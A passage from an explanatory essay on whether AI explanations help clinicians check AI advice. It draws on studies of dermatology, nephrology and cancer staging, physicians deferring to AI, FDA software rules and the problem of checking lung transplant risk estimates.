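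In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone (*p* = 0.013). With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The averages in both experiments combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so accuracy could have risen because specialists caught more errors or because they followed more good advice.

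### Checking the model instead of the answer

Clinicians often check whether a model reasons the way they do. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics as they used AICare, an assistant that let them explore which features had influenced its output. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly (*p* = 0.018), but their diagnostic accuracy did not. Such a small study could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy.

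Clinicians trusted the model more when its influential features matched what they knew about how a disease works. This check can expose a badly built model, but it is weak evidence that the advice is right for a particular patient. A model that relies heavily on age, body weight and creatinine agrees with medical knowledge about apixaban but can still apply the wrong threshold. A clinician who sees that the model uses sensible features may become more confident in a wrong dose.

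*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations for medical images. It found that explanations with many mistakes made people perform worse when the AI was right, and that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. A genuine quotation that leaves out the label's three criteria could mislead a doctor about apixaban in the same way.

An explanation may also let a clinician check only part of the answer. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about explanations for an AI that judged how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions for errors, but not how the AI had combined the lesions into an overall stage. They most trusted the type that followed their own clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort.

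### What expertise changes

A pharmacist who knows the apixaban rule can reject the wrong dose without an explanation. A doctor who has forgotten the rule needs to see the label. The patient may not know what creatinine is, and would also need someone to explain the label.

Written reasons are least helpful to people who couldn't have reached the right answer themselves, because recognising a false reason usually takes the same knowledge. The dermatology study's lead author, Xu, similarly told Columbia DBMI that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may be convinced partly by the explanation itself.

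The study's comparison with 320 medical students gives this idea some support. The students did the same task as the physicians, and a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right (*p* = 0.037). But this label also fits someone who ignores the AI and can't diagnose the cases it gets wrong. Less skilled people would therefore look more deferential even if they followed the AI no more often.

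Seeing the AI's answer first may weaken the protection of expertise. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first than when their own diagnosis did. The main text reports no significance test for this difference, and final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would at least give them something to compare it with.

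A medical licence doesn't guarantee the expertise needed to check a piece of AI advice. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes dentists, physical therapists and clinical social workers, and the primary care physicians in the dermatology study could rarely name the skin disease. Even specialists can respond to an explanation by becoming warier of AI advice in general, as the stroke therapists did when counterfactuals led them to reject more correct scores along with wrong ones.

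Source documents could reduce the expertise a clinician needs to check AI advice, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues gave physicians a guideline or study to open, so their results are of little use for judging the kind of evidence the FDA asks for. The closest comparison is Jain and colleagues' experiment, in which quotations from web searches helped crowdworkers judge difficult claims as long as the AI's verdict was hidden. Clinicians know more than crowdworkers but have less time, and audits of medical citations show that the sources can be faulty or too numerous to read.

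### When nobody can know the answer yet

Clinicians can't verify some advice before they act on it, just as nobody can verify in advance that a defendant will reoffend. One of the FDA's examples of software that may fall outside device rules estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. If a surgeon gets an estimate of 20%, even the outcome won't show whether the estimate was right, because a patient with a 20% risk will usually survive but could die.

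Information about the algorithm is now the main evidence, although it was useless for catching one wrong dose. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, about 20 should die, and the number would rarely fall below 12 or rise above 28 by chance. If 35 died, the hospital would have good reason to think the estimates were too low, but it could learn this only from many patients, and too late for most of them.

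The surgeon can still check the basis of the estimate for one patient. She can check whether the software has the right age and test results, and whether the patients in the underlying studies resembled hers. If the studies excluded everyone over 70 and her patient is 74, the 20% estimate might be accurate, but the studies don't support it for this patient.
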